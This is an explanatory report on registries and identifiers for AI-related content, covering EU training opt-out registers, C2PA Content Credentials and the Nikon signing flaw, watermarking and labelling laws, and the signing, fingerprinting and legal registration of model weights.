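A 2019 EU directive lets people copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights-holder has expressly opted out. For works on the public web, the opt-out can be a machine-readable notice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and obeying these notices, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains.

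Many notices are in robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should not visit. The file applies to pages on that site, not to every copy of a work. A photographer whose picture has spread to a newspaper's site, a fan page and ten pirate sites controls none of those sites' robots.txt files.

A register of fingerprints would cover the picture wherever it was copied. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender for a study of the idea, with an estimated value of €300,000, according to the Publications Office of the EU. The study appeared in July 2026 and found a register feasible. A rights-holder would compute a work's ISCC code, create a record and add the opt-out. A developer would compute the code of each file it had collected, look it up in the register and drop the files that matched. The rights-holder could also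 change the opt-out later, which is impractical when the notice is inside files that other people hold.

An EU study proposed a pilot registry for AI training opt-outs, with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). The register would not store works, sell licences or decide who owns what (Pinsent Masons, *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*). Someone could therefore opt out another person's work, so the study also had to consider how to settle disputes.

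A similar register, the Commission-funded pilot CommonsDB, already exists for works that are out of copyright or openly licensed. It holds over 6.6 million verified declarations and is the largest known public register built on ISCC, according to *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026). The paper proposes many separate registers, each close to the people who know the works, with the EU's intellectual property office certifying them and combining their records. This looks a little like the regional internet registries under IANA, except that two copyright registers could hold contradictory entries for the same song.

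The Commission has not committed to building the opt-out register. It will consider next steps in light of the study, according to OPI's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*. It also ran a wider copyright consultation until 3 November, as The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports. Creative Commons responded in *Key Issues* (2026) by asking for a common standard and an EU register. The publishers' association STM objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the register would be expensive and would not settle whether AI companies comply. The UK considered a "do not train" register in 2024 but shelved the wider plan after creators complained about the burden of opting out.

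Separate EU talks on which existing notices developers must obey have stalled. The Commission had hoped to agree on a list after two workshops, but participants disagreed so much at the June workshop that the Commission postponed the other. *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on a website run by a technology trade association, says none of the seven options was suitable. It also criticizes the Commission for keeping such associations out of the workshops.

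### Four companies and a robots.txt signal

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common notice since early 2025. Its AI Preferences group planned to finish in August 2025 and then moved the date to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, but it missed both deadlines.

The group's August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two uses that a notice can allow or forbid: search and training generative models. A site that allows search but not training would publish "train-ai=n, search=y". If two notices about the same work conflict, the stricter one applies. According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), the group has mostly agreed on these two definitions, but members still disagree about a broader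 category that would include a chatbot looking up an article to answer a question.

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI backed a simpler signal outside the formal process. Kelley, an Anthropic employee, describes it in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF. A robots.txt file normally names a crawler and then lists the pages it should avoid. Under the proposal, a website operator replaces the crawler's name with a word that stands for AI training. Many crawlers can already read this format, and the operator no longer has to add each new crawler to the file.

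All four companies have committed to supporting the signal by 2027, and Cooper expects it could become the standard in practice whatever the IETF decides. Cooper also points out that the signal has no matching option for search, although two of the companies account for almost the entire web search market. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and encourages other AI providers to join. Like any robots.txt rule, the signal doesn't help photographers whose pictures are on other people's sites.

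### Who has to look it up

An opt-out register has the same weakness as the list of stolen phones, which has no effect on networks whose operators never download it. Training on a listed picture works just as well as training on an unlisted one, and a developer that skips the check saves time and gets more data. Keller and Thomson state that their notices do not ensure compliance.

European law gives developers a reason to check, and the Commission's AI Office has had powers to enforce it since August 2026. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, including the 10% of web domains from which they collected the most (smaller companies may list fewer). An author can learn from the summary that a developer collected pages from a large newspaper's site, but not whether a particular article was among them, and a small site may not be listed.

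### Proving what a model learned from

A model's weights contain no list of the works it was trained on, so outsiders have to test how the model behaves. The most direct test is to give the model the opening of an article and see whether it continues word for word. A long exact match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. But the developer may have collected the text from a quotation on another site, so the match doesn't prove that anyone ignored the original site's notice. Models also memorise relatively little of the text that appears only once in their training data, so a failed test is very weak evidence that the article wasn't used.

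Another test uses models' tendency to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar new text. When the training set is very large, the difference is often too small to distinguish an article in it from a new one written in an ordinary style.

An author can get firmer evidence by planning ahead. The author writes 1,000 equally strange sentences, publishes one at random and keeps the other 999 secret. Later, the author measures the probability the model assigns to each sentence. If the model never trained on the published sentence, that sentence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest. But the author may have to publish it many times before the model learns it, and developers often delete repeated text. The test also requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal.

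Developers can provide much better evidence themselves. They can publish a hash of their data list before training and save snapshots of the model along the way, as Shavit proposed for checking computation. An inspector could then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of training from one snapshot, using the listed data, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. Unlisted data in that stretch would normally change the result, but the inspector would miss any used in stretches that nobody repeats. The inspector also needs access to material that most companies treat as a trade secret.

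This matters in a case before the EU's Court of Justice, in which Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the court's adviser found on 3 November that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and called the questions about training hypothetical. Szpunar accepted, however, that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users' queries. The opinion does not bind the court.

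Fingerprints give works a fairly lasting identity, and looking up a file before training takes little effort. The other conditions for a registry are mostly missing. Anyone can create a work, so no list can be complete from the start, and neither the work nor the model depends on registration. Unusually, the people who register are eager to do so because they want protection, but the developers who have to consult the registry can gain by avoiding it.

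### How a Content Credential works

Content from a model or camera is easier to certify because the program or device that makes it can sign it immediately. The main standard is the Content Credential, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021. Anyone can use C2PA's specifications for free.

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera computes a hash of the image and writes a set of statements about it. C2PA (2025) requires two statements. One records what someone did to the content, such as "created" or "edited", and the other contains the hash, which ties the statements to this exact file. The camera may add the time, place and lens. It then signs the set with its secret key and stores the result, called a manifest, inside the image file along with a certificate for the key.

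The camera can also send a hash to a time-stamping authority, a service that returns it with a signed date. The time-stamp shows that the camera signed before its certificate expired. A camera without an internet connection can still sign, and the photographer can add the time-stamp later, before the certificate expires.

When someone brightens the picture, the old hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard writes a new manifest and lists the earlier version as an ingredient. An image generator writes the same kind of manifest but records that an algorithm made the picture, and can list the user's prompt as an ingredient.

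To check a picture, a program recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and traces the certificate to an issuer on a trust list. If every check succeeds, the statements in the credentials come from an approved product, and nobody has altered them or the picture since. But C2PA says that credentials do not establish whether the information in them is true.

### From the interim list to the official one

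C2PA relied on an unofficial interim trust list for its first few years. In 2025 it launched a conformance programme with an official list of certificate issuers. These issuers may issue certificates only to products that have passed an evaluation, and each certificate records how demanding the evaluation was, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. A parallel list covers time-stamping authorities.

C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, so it accepts no new entries. Certificates issued under it will gradually expire, but pictures signed while those certificates were valid still pass under the older rules. Checking programs may keep using both lists if they show users which one a picture passed. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the public Verify website was still using the interim list after the freeze, so even the standard's own supporters had not finished switching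 lists.

The official list identifies trusted products rather than trusted people. C2PA removed the identities of people and organisations from its core standard in January 2024, and a separate group now develops ways to add them (Quinn, 2025, *C2PA and Media Provenance updates*). A credential can therefore show that a particular kind of camera took a picture without showing who held the camera. News organisations care more about identifying the publisher than the product, and their technical body, the IPTC, keeps its own list of verified publishers. France Télévisions already signs its daily news.

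### The pug in the cockpit

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released a software update that added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera. Within about a week, a user known as Horshack found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken.

The flaw was in the multiple-exposure feature, which combines several shots into one picture. Horshack owned two Z6 IIIs, only one of which had the signing feature. He photographed a screenshot with the other camera and used the raw file as one of the exposures on the signing camera. That camera made a new picture from the file and signed it as a picture it had taken.

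Horshack then removed the need for a second photo. He wrote a program that converted any digital image to Nikon's raw format, and used it on a picture he had made with Google's Gemini of a pug flying a passenger jet. The camera signed the converted image too, and an online checking tool accepted the credential. The result was almost black and white because Horshack had not yet written the full colour conversion, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*.

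Nikon confirmed a technical problem on 4 September and suspended the service. It later told customers that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of origin. A time-stamp normally lets a picture remain valid after its certificate is revoked, but this flaw had existed since the first day, so a date could not separate genuine pictures from forged ones.

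Horshack faked a credential without breaking current cryptography, which C2PA's FAQ page says would be necessary. The secret key stayed in the camera and every signature was genuine, just as the Softaculous attacker got a genuine website certificate by diverting the issuer's test. A trust list can only be as reliable as the weakest product on it, so evaluators would have to find flaws like the camera's in obscure features before approving a product. Even a camera without flaws can sign a genuine photo of a fake picture shown on a good screen.

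### Missing credentials

Anyone can remove a credential, though forging one takes skill. A screenshot of a picture doesn't include its credential, and many websites strip it when they compress uploaded pictures. Quinn, who promotes the standard among publishers, lists this as an obvious shortcoming.

A viewer can therefore learn very little from a missing credential. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 pictures in a news feed come from AI, the generators mark 90% of theirs, and none of the real photos has a credential.

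| Share of marks lost before the pictures reach the feed | AI pictures that arrive marked | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 270 | 4% |
| 50% | 135 | 19% |
| 80% | 54 | 26% |

Before looking for a mark, a viewer would put the chance that an image is AI-generated at 30%. If most marks get lost, finding none lowers that chance only to 26%. Marks that survive are still informative, since an honest user has little reason to label a real photo as AI-generated.

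C2PA's remedy is an invisible watermark, which slightly alters a picture's pixels to encode an identifying number. The number often survives a screenshot or compression, and a checking program can use it to fetch a stored copy of the manifest. The program can also find the manifest from a fingerprint, which doesn't require altering the picture. Adobe has released a free watermarking method called TrustMark, and C2PA has defined a way to search across several watermarking systems.

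This remedy makes a credential depend on a registry, because somebody has to store the manifests and keep them available. Quinn notes that Adobe has its own database. If a picture's manifest is in a database that the checker doesn't search, the picture looks the same as one with no manifest.

A recovered manifest is also weaker evidence than an embedded one. The compressed picture no longer matches the hash in the manifest, so the checker has to judge whether it is close enough to the original. A forger might copy the watermark from a real photo onto a fake one, and the checker would then retrieve the real photo's manifest. Showing the two photos side by side would expose this, if the database has kept the original. Determined users can also damage many watermarks by adding noise or running the picture through another AI model.

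### What a credential gives away

The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that credentials can collect a lot of data about people, including exactly where they took a picture. The standard lets users remove some of this information but not all of it, and C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that removed information may sometimes remain accessible. Credentials are supposed to be optional, but the companies that build them into products can override that. People can also link credentials to commercial or government identity systems.

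C2PA can fairly point out that its core standard no longer includes people's names, but that protects a photographer less if a photo's time and place are enough to work out who was there.

The group also objects that a missing credential can lower trust in a picture. Someone who films police violence may have good reasons to remove anything that identifies the camera, and viewers might then dismiss the footage. This objection is hard to answer because the same suspicion would make people depend on credentials, much as networks depend on registered addresses. Few people would bother to mark their pictures if unmarked ones were trusted just as much, but strong distrust of unmarked pictures would discredit anonymous witnesses.

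### Labelling laws

Governments have begun to require marks on AI-generated content. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to add machine-readable marks to their output that are as robust as is technically feasible, but it does not prescribe a single technology. People who publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, with looser rules for art. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, with a voluntary code of practice to explain how to comply.

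China's rules, which took effect in September 2025, go further. Providers must generally add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a number for the item. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't find it, but the uploader says the content is AI-generated or they detect other signs that it is, they must tell viewers that it may be. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

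California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and sound from generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free tool to detect it, or face penalties of $5,000 a day for each violation. Legislators postponed the start from January to August 2026. They also required large platforms to show users any provenance data they find, starting in January 2027, and camera makers to offer a signing option in new models, starting in 2028.

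The platform rules could make the biggest difference, for the same reason company identifiers spread when European investment firms had to ask for them. A few large platforms handle most of the pictures people see, and they can check a mark automatically when someone uploads a file. If they also stop deleting credentials, the losses in the table above would fall. But China's metadata format differs from C2PA's, so a program that checks pictures from everywhere has to read both.

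The people who most want to deceive can avoid all these rules. Anyone who downloads an open image model can usually delete the code that adds the mark, and a generator on a home computer has no provider for a regulator to fine. Credentials are easy to check, and there are few large generators and camera makers, but the mark is easily lost and a picture looks just as good without it. Credentials are therefore most useful to people who want to prove where their own pictures came from. A news agency, for example, can benefit from signing every photo if its customers refuse unsigned ones. But where viewers are used to pictures without credentials, a forger loses nothing by leaving a fake unsigned.

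## Can model weights be given an identifier that survives copying and editing?

The exact identifier for a model's weights is a hash of the files that contain them. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes, which a laptop can hash in a minute or so. Everyone who hashes the same files gets the same result, whatever the model is called. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and people routinely compress published weights to fit smaller computers, train them further on their own data (fine-tuning), or blend several models into one.

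### Signing a model

A hash alone doesn't show who published the files. People who download a model from a public website have no indication that it matches what the developer meant to release, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer led the project.

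*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list, so one signature covers the whole model. The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model to add it.

Anyone who checks the signature has to know whose key made it. Publishers can use a company certificate, a bare key or a self-signed certificate, though the last two prove little unless the downloader already knows whose they are. The tool's default is Sigstore, a signing service that lets publishers prove who they are with an existing account. It issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Anyone can check a model's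 signature against the log, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes. A company that watches the log can see if a rogue employee has signed a model in its name.

A valid signature and log entry prove that someone with control of a particular account signed exactly these files. They don't prove who trained the model or what data went into it. Anyone can download another developer's model and sign it under their own name, sometimes for innocent reasons. For example, NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a "Signed" badge on the company's catalogue page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, and users check signatures in that catalogue with NVIDIA's certificate.

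Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in that catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's website for sharing data and models, has tested automatically signing each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. As with route authorisations, signing helps only if the people who receive the models check the signatures.

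### Four files that do the same thing

A tiny network shows why a hash can't identify a model after ordinary changes. The network takes one number as input and has two hidden units, which do the calculations between input and output. The first unit multiplies the input by 1.26 and the second multiplies it by 0.73. Each replaces a negative result with zero. The network then adds twice the first result to three times the second. For an input of 10, the output is 2 × 12.6 + 3 × 7.3 = 47.1.

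| Version | Numbers in the file | Output for an input of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.26, 0.73, 2, 3 | 47.1 |
| Hidden units swapped | 0.73, 1.26, 3, 2 | 47.1 |
| First unit doubled, its share of the output halved | 2.52, 0.73, 1, 3 | 47.1 |
| Rounded to one decimal place | 1.3, 0.7, 2, 3 | 47.0 |

The first three versions give the same output for every input, and the fourth gives very similar output. Yet all four files have different hashes, and the hashes don't show that the files are related.

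A registry couldn't list every equivalent version of a model's weights in advance. The hidden units in a 1,000-unit layer can be arranged in 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 orders, a number with 2,568 digits. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that consistently reordering the units in a standard large language model leaves its output unchanged, apart from tiny rounding errors in practice.

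### Sampling the same half a million numbers

A model fingerprint is a measurement of a model's weights or behaviour that people can use to recognise the model and others derived from it. Like the fingerprint of a photo, it should change only slightly when someone makes a small edit to the model.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that compares a model with 37 well-known base models. It works with Hugging Face, a website that hosts nearly three million model repositories. For a model with seven billion weights, the tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of the 15-gigabyte file. This takes about two minutes and doesn't require running the model.

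Each layer of a language model contains several large grids of numbers, each with a particular function. modelDNA reads 524,288 numbers from each grid, in 32 blocks of 16,384. It chooses the blocks with a random-number generator that starts from a value computed from the grid's function and layer, so it reads the same positions in any two models whose grids are the same size. If it chose new positions each time, it might compare the 5,000th number in one model with the 80,000th in the other, and identical copies would look unrelated.

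The tool compares the two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. The cosine is 1 if one list is a scaled-up copy of the other and close to 0 if the lists are unrelated. For example, if fine-tuning changes 3, −1, 2 to 3.1, −0.9, 2, the cosine is 0.999. An unrelated list such as 2, 2, −1 has a cosine of 0.18 with the original by chance. With half a million numbers, chance agreements and disagreements nearly cancel, so the cosine of unrelated lists should be within a few thousandths of zero.

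Rounding barely affects this score. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a copy of Mistral-7B that someone had compressed to 4.4 gigabytes by rounding most of its numbers to about four bits each. It scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The copy's hash would have been no closer to the parent's than to any other file's.

Reordering does affect the cosine, because the same positions no longer hold matching numbers. Reordering can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, the program that converts models to this compressed format reorders some of the numbers in models built like Llama, so modelDNA has to undo that before comparing them.

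The tool also computes three other kinds of score. The first compares how widely the numbers in each layer are spread, and the second compares some short lists of numbers that the tool reads in full. The third compares the grids' singular values, which measure how strongly each grid stretches its input in different directions. Reordering a grid's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values.

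### From four scores to a verdict

The tool combines the four average scores, *s*₁ to *s*₄, into a probability *p* that one model descends from the other:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄

The constants *b* and *w*₁ to *w*₄ come from artificial models whose parentage was known. None of the *w*s can be negative, so a higher similarity never lowers the probability. If the tool can't compute a score, for example because the grids have different sizes, it uses the average score for unrelated models. This makes "no match" more likely. Bin Adil and Aamir prefer this because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed relative.

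The tool names a parent when the probability is 0.90 or more, and reports whether the model looks like an exact copy, a compressed copy, a fine-tune or something more heavily altered. It labels the evidence suggestive when the probability is between 0.50 and 0.90. Even its strongest verdict is only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with descent from the named parent.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models whose publishers had documented their parentage, but left two out of the scoring because they expected the tool to be unable to judge them. For each of the other 13, it picked the right parent from eight candidates with a probability of at least 0.94. None of the 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90. The highest scored 0.66, which counts as suggestive, although the report describes the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty.

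This is a good result, but the sample is small. A tool that wrongly matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 107 of them. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a model unrelated to all 37 base models would be wrongly matched with at least one almost two times in three. The true rate may be far lower, but 107 pairs are too few to establish that. With only 13 related pairs tested, the tool could also miss as many as one related model in five.

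One of the two models set aside was SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by stacking copied layers of Mistral-7B, going from 32 layers to 48. The tool reported no match and noted that the layer counts differed. A registry that treated "no match" as proof of independent development would have wrongly listed SOLAR as unrelated to Mistral. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) used a different method, matching the models layer by layer, and found that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24.

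Blended models have several parents, so a registry entry would need room for more than one. The shared sampling positions help here too, because a blend's sampled numbers are roughly its parents' numbers mixed in the same proportions. For a published blend of 36% one model, 34% a second and 30% a third, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1% using only the fingerprints and a list of possible parents, which they had to supply. The tool still did not certify the model as a blend, because two of the parents were very similar.

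### Fingerprints from behaviour

Other methods run the model. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives each model 250 unfinished sentences and records the 20 words or word fragments it ranks as most likely to come next. The score is the number of items two models' lists share, divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists with 15 items in common score 15/25, or 0.6.

When TokenPrint compared two models with copies compressed to four bits per weight, the copies scored 0.82 and 0.85 for similarity to their originals. The highest score between two different models was 0.81, for a Qwen model and the same model after training to follow instructions. Pairs with no known relationship averaged 0.22. So TokenPrint can barely distinguish a compressed copy from a closely related model, but it easily distinguishes both from most unrelated models.

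A more serious problem is that models trained on the same data can look as if one descends from the other. Three pairs of models trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48, while three fine-tuned models averaged only 0.39 against their parents. Comparing weights is a better way to distinguish descent from shared data. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Their method matched the models that shared starting weights but not those that shared only training data.

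Tang and colleagues' method falls between these approaches. They give the model 200 prompts and measure how much each layer changes the numbers passing through it, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the numbers have moved from their starting values. All three measurements are lengths, so reordering the units doesn't change them, just as (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5.

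In their test on 56 models, the new method correctly sorted all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs. A method that compares weights by cosine, like modelDNA's, missed about 8% of the related pairs it could compare but matched no unrelated pairs. Three methods that compare models' internal states wrongly matched most unrelated pairs, though a stricter threshold would have helped. The new method was also less affected by extensive further training. CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion words and word fragments, scored 0.999 against Llama 2 with the new method and 0.53 with the cosine method.

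Each fingerprint is less than 0.3 megabytes, so one ordinary hard drive could hold a fingerprint for every repository on Hugging Face. But someone would first have to run every model with access to its internal numbers. The test also assumed that the model's owner keeps the prompts secret, and that secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to repeat a registry's check.

### Huawei, Alibaba and a score of 0.927

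On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had said it trained the model from scratch. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured the spread of the numbers in four types of grid in each layer. Plotted by layer, these measurements form four curves per model. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927.

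Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). TMTPost reports that the accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei said it had used some open-source code and properly marked it, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The notice fits both accounts, because a company can reuse another's code and still train its own weights.

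Two models can have a correlation of 0.927 even if neither developer copied anything, because any two curves that rise steadily from the first layer to the last will correlate strongly. Interpreting the score therefore requires a background distribution, which is the range of scores for pairs of models known to be unrelated. A score of 0.927 is strong evidence of copying if one unrelated pair in 10,000 scores higher, but weak evidence if one in ten does.

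Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, though pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. They also found that the curves stayed similar when Alibaba converted one of its own models to the kind of design that Pangu uses. But twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to show how often an unrelated pair would score above 0.9, and the sample included more Qwen models than models from any other family.

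Later tests of the same measurement gave conflicting results. Zhang and Goldstein report that it correctly sorted 99.6% of cases in a benchmark of related and unrelated models. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs and found that scores for independently developed models overlapped substantially with scores for different-sized models from the same series. The 0.927 score was therefore a good reason to investigate Huawei's account but not enough to reject it. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu Pro MoE among models of unclear origin.

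Both companies had published their weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir seem to overstate the problem when they say that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. The dispute lacked an agreed test, with a threshold and background set before anyone knew the result, and a referee whom both sides accepted. HonestAGI was a poor substitute for such a referee because its members were effectively anonymous, it accused Huawei's staff of knowing misconduct, and its analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, where it had first appeared.

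### What fingerprints miss

More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent model, according to research that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Some of these have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch. Naming a parent is optional, and nobody verifies the entry, so a registry would need fingerprints to identify undocumented parents. But a fingerprint can only identify a parent that is already in the database.

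A similarity score also doesn't show which model came first. A transparency log can help by showing that a file existed by a certain date, but a thief could log a stolen model before its owner does.

Distillation leaves no trace of the original model in the new one's weights, because the developer trains the new model on the original's answers without copying its weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, made smaller versions of its R1 model by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. A weight fingerprint would correctly trace these smaller models to Qwen or Llama but show no connection with R1.

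People who set out to disguise a model have also defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

### Secret weights

The companies with the strongest models usually keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet. Such a company could register a hash of its weights without revealing them, because nobody can work out the weights from the hash. If an inspector later received the weights, the hash would show whether they were the ones the company had registered.

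The hash wouldn't show that the company was using those weights to serve its customers. The company could register one model and run another, or replace the model later without updating the entry. It could also submit a fingerprint, but outsiders couldn't check that either. Unless an inspector gets access to the servers, the registry has to rely on what the company reports.

Outsiders can still compare how models behave. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to recognise a model from the probabilities of its possible one-token answers (a token is a word or part of one). In a test on 165 models available online, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of true identity claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from the same model typically are. A result like this justifies asking the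 company what it is running, but it doesn't prove the weights are the same.

The method can also miss a model's real ancestor. One of Nvidia's models descends from Llama, according to its documentation, but after heavy further training its answers were closer to Qwen's than to Llama's. So behaviour can cast doubt on a developer's registry entry but can't confirm it.

### Why register a file that works anyway?

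A registry of weights would probably need both a hash for each exact version and a fingerprint to suggest which versions belong to the same family. Together they give public models a usable identity, though family membership can only be established as probable. Checking them takes little computation for anyone who has the files.

The other conditions are much harder to meet. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, but once they publish the weights, anyone can copy or modify them, and the copies run just as well without being registered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than three million downloads a month for one open-weight OpenAI model and points out that no developer can reliably stop people from using existing copies.

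Some people would also benefit from not registering their models. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of language models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. The people who made them may not want a record that leads back to them, and neither would a company that passed off someone else's model as its own. A legal duty to register would be easier to enforce against established companies than against anonymous uploaders.

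Honest publishers have a reason to sign their models, because a signature helps users avoid a tampered copy released under the publisher's name. A website such as Hugging Face could strengthen that incentive by refusing unsigned models or ranking them lower in searches. It could also scan each upload and ask the uploader about any likely parent model they hadn't mentioned. These checks would cover a large share of public models without requiring users to do anything, but people could still share files directly or use a website that didn't check.

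## What can a register of models kept by law record?

A government that can make developers declare their models doesn't have to recognise the models from their weights. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued for such a register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Officials knew only what companies chose to disclose, and couldn't tell who was building more powerful models or who would get to use them. Stockbrokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already had to register, so the requirement would not have been unusual.

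Under the proposal, each country would list models slightly more capable than GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, data and known abilities, but would not hand over the weights. Using an unregistered model would be illegal for anyone, including a government department, so customers would ask developers for proof of registration.

The ban on using unregistered models would give developers a reason to register, although a model's weights run just as well without registration. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals would lose those customers if it were illegal for them to buy its unregistered model. Company identifiers spread in Europe for the same reason.

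Hadfield and colleagues expected compliance to come mostly from people who meant no harm, and thought the register would help reveal those who stayed out. But it would list only the developers who registered, so officials would still need tips, customers' reports or records of large chip purchases to find the others.

### What a developer would file

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed design. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10^26 operations or 10^14 tokens of data, or if it used at least 10^12 weights at a time when running. A model trained with only 10^23 operations would also qualify if it specialised in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or hacking, or if tests showed that it made such work easier. These thresholds excluded every model released before 2024.

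Developers would register a model before giving the public access. They would report its size, training computation, data sources, chips, security measures, test results and how much of the model they were publishing, and they would update the entry twice a year. Most of the entry would be visible only to approved officials, but anyone could check whether a model was registered. Each model would have a unique identifier, and its developer would get a digital certificate to show customers.

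The register also has to handle models that come in many versions. GPT-3 began as a family of eight models and grew to at least fifty. A family could share one entry, and developers would file in full again only when a version exceeded the previous maximum by about 20%, for example in size or training computation. To stop developers from putting everything into one family, every model in it would have to meet the requirements for the most capable one.

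McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a share of their annual turnover, but they rely mainly on business customers to refuse unregistered models. They think prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste officials' time.

If companies have to register models only before public release, the register will omit models they use only internally. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the newest scored well above its best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can cause harm before release, for instance if someone steals it, but they considered earlier registration too demanding as a first step.

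### Services, uses and companies

The registers that governments have actually set up differ from this design and from each other.

| System | Who or what it covers | Main contents | What the public can see | Penalty for not complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's algorithm and generative AI filings | Public services that generate content or can influence opinion | Provider, area of use, self-assessment | Names and filing numbers | Up to 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules |
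| EU high-risk database | Certain uses, such as hiring and education | Provider, purpose, status | Most entries, but not those for policing or migration | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU notification of large models | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notice to the European Commission | A list of models | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Names, offices, owners, contacts | A list of developers | $1,000 a day |
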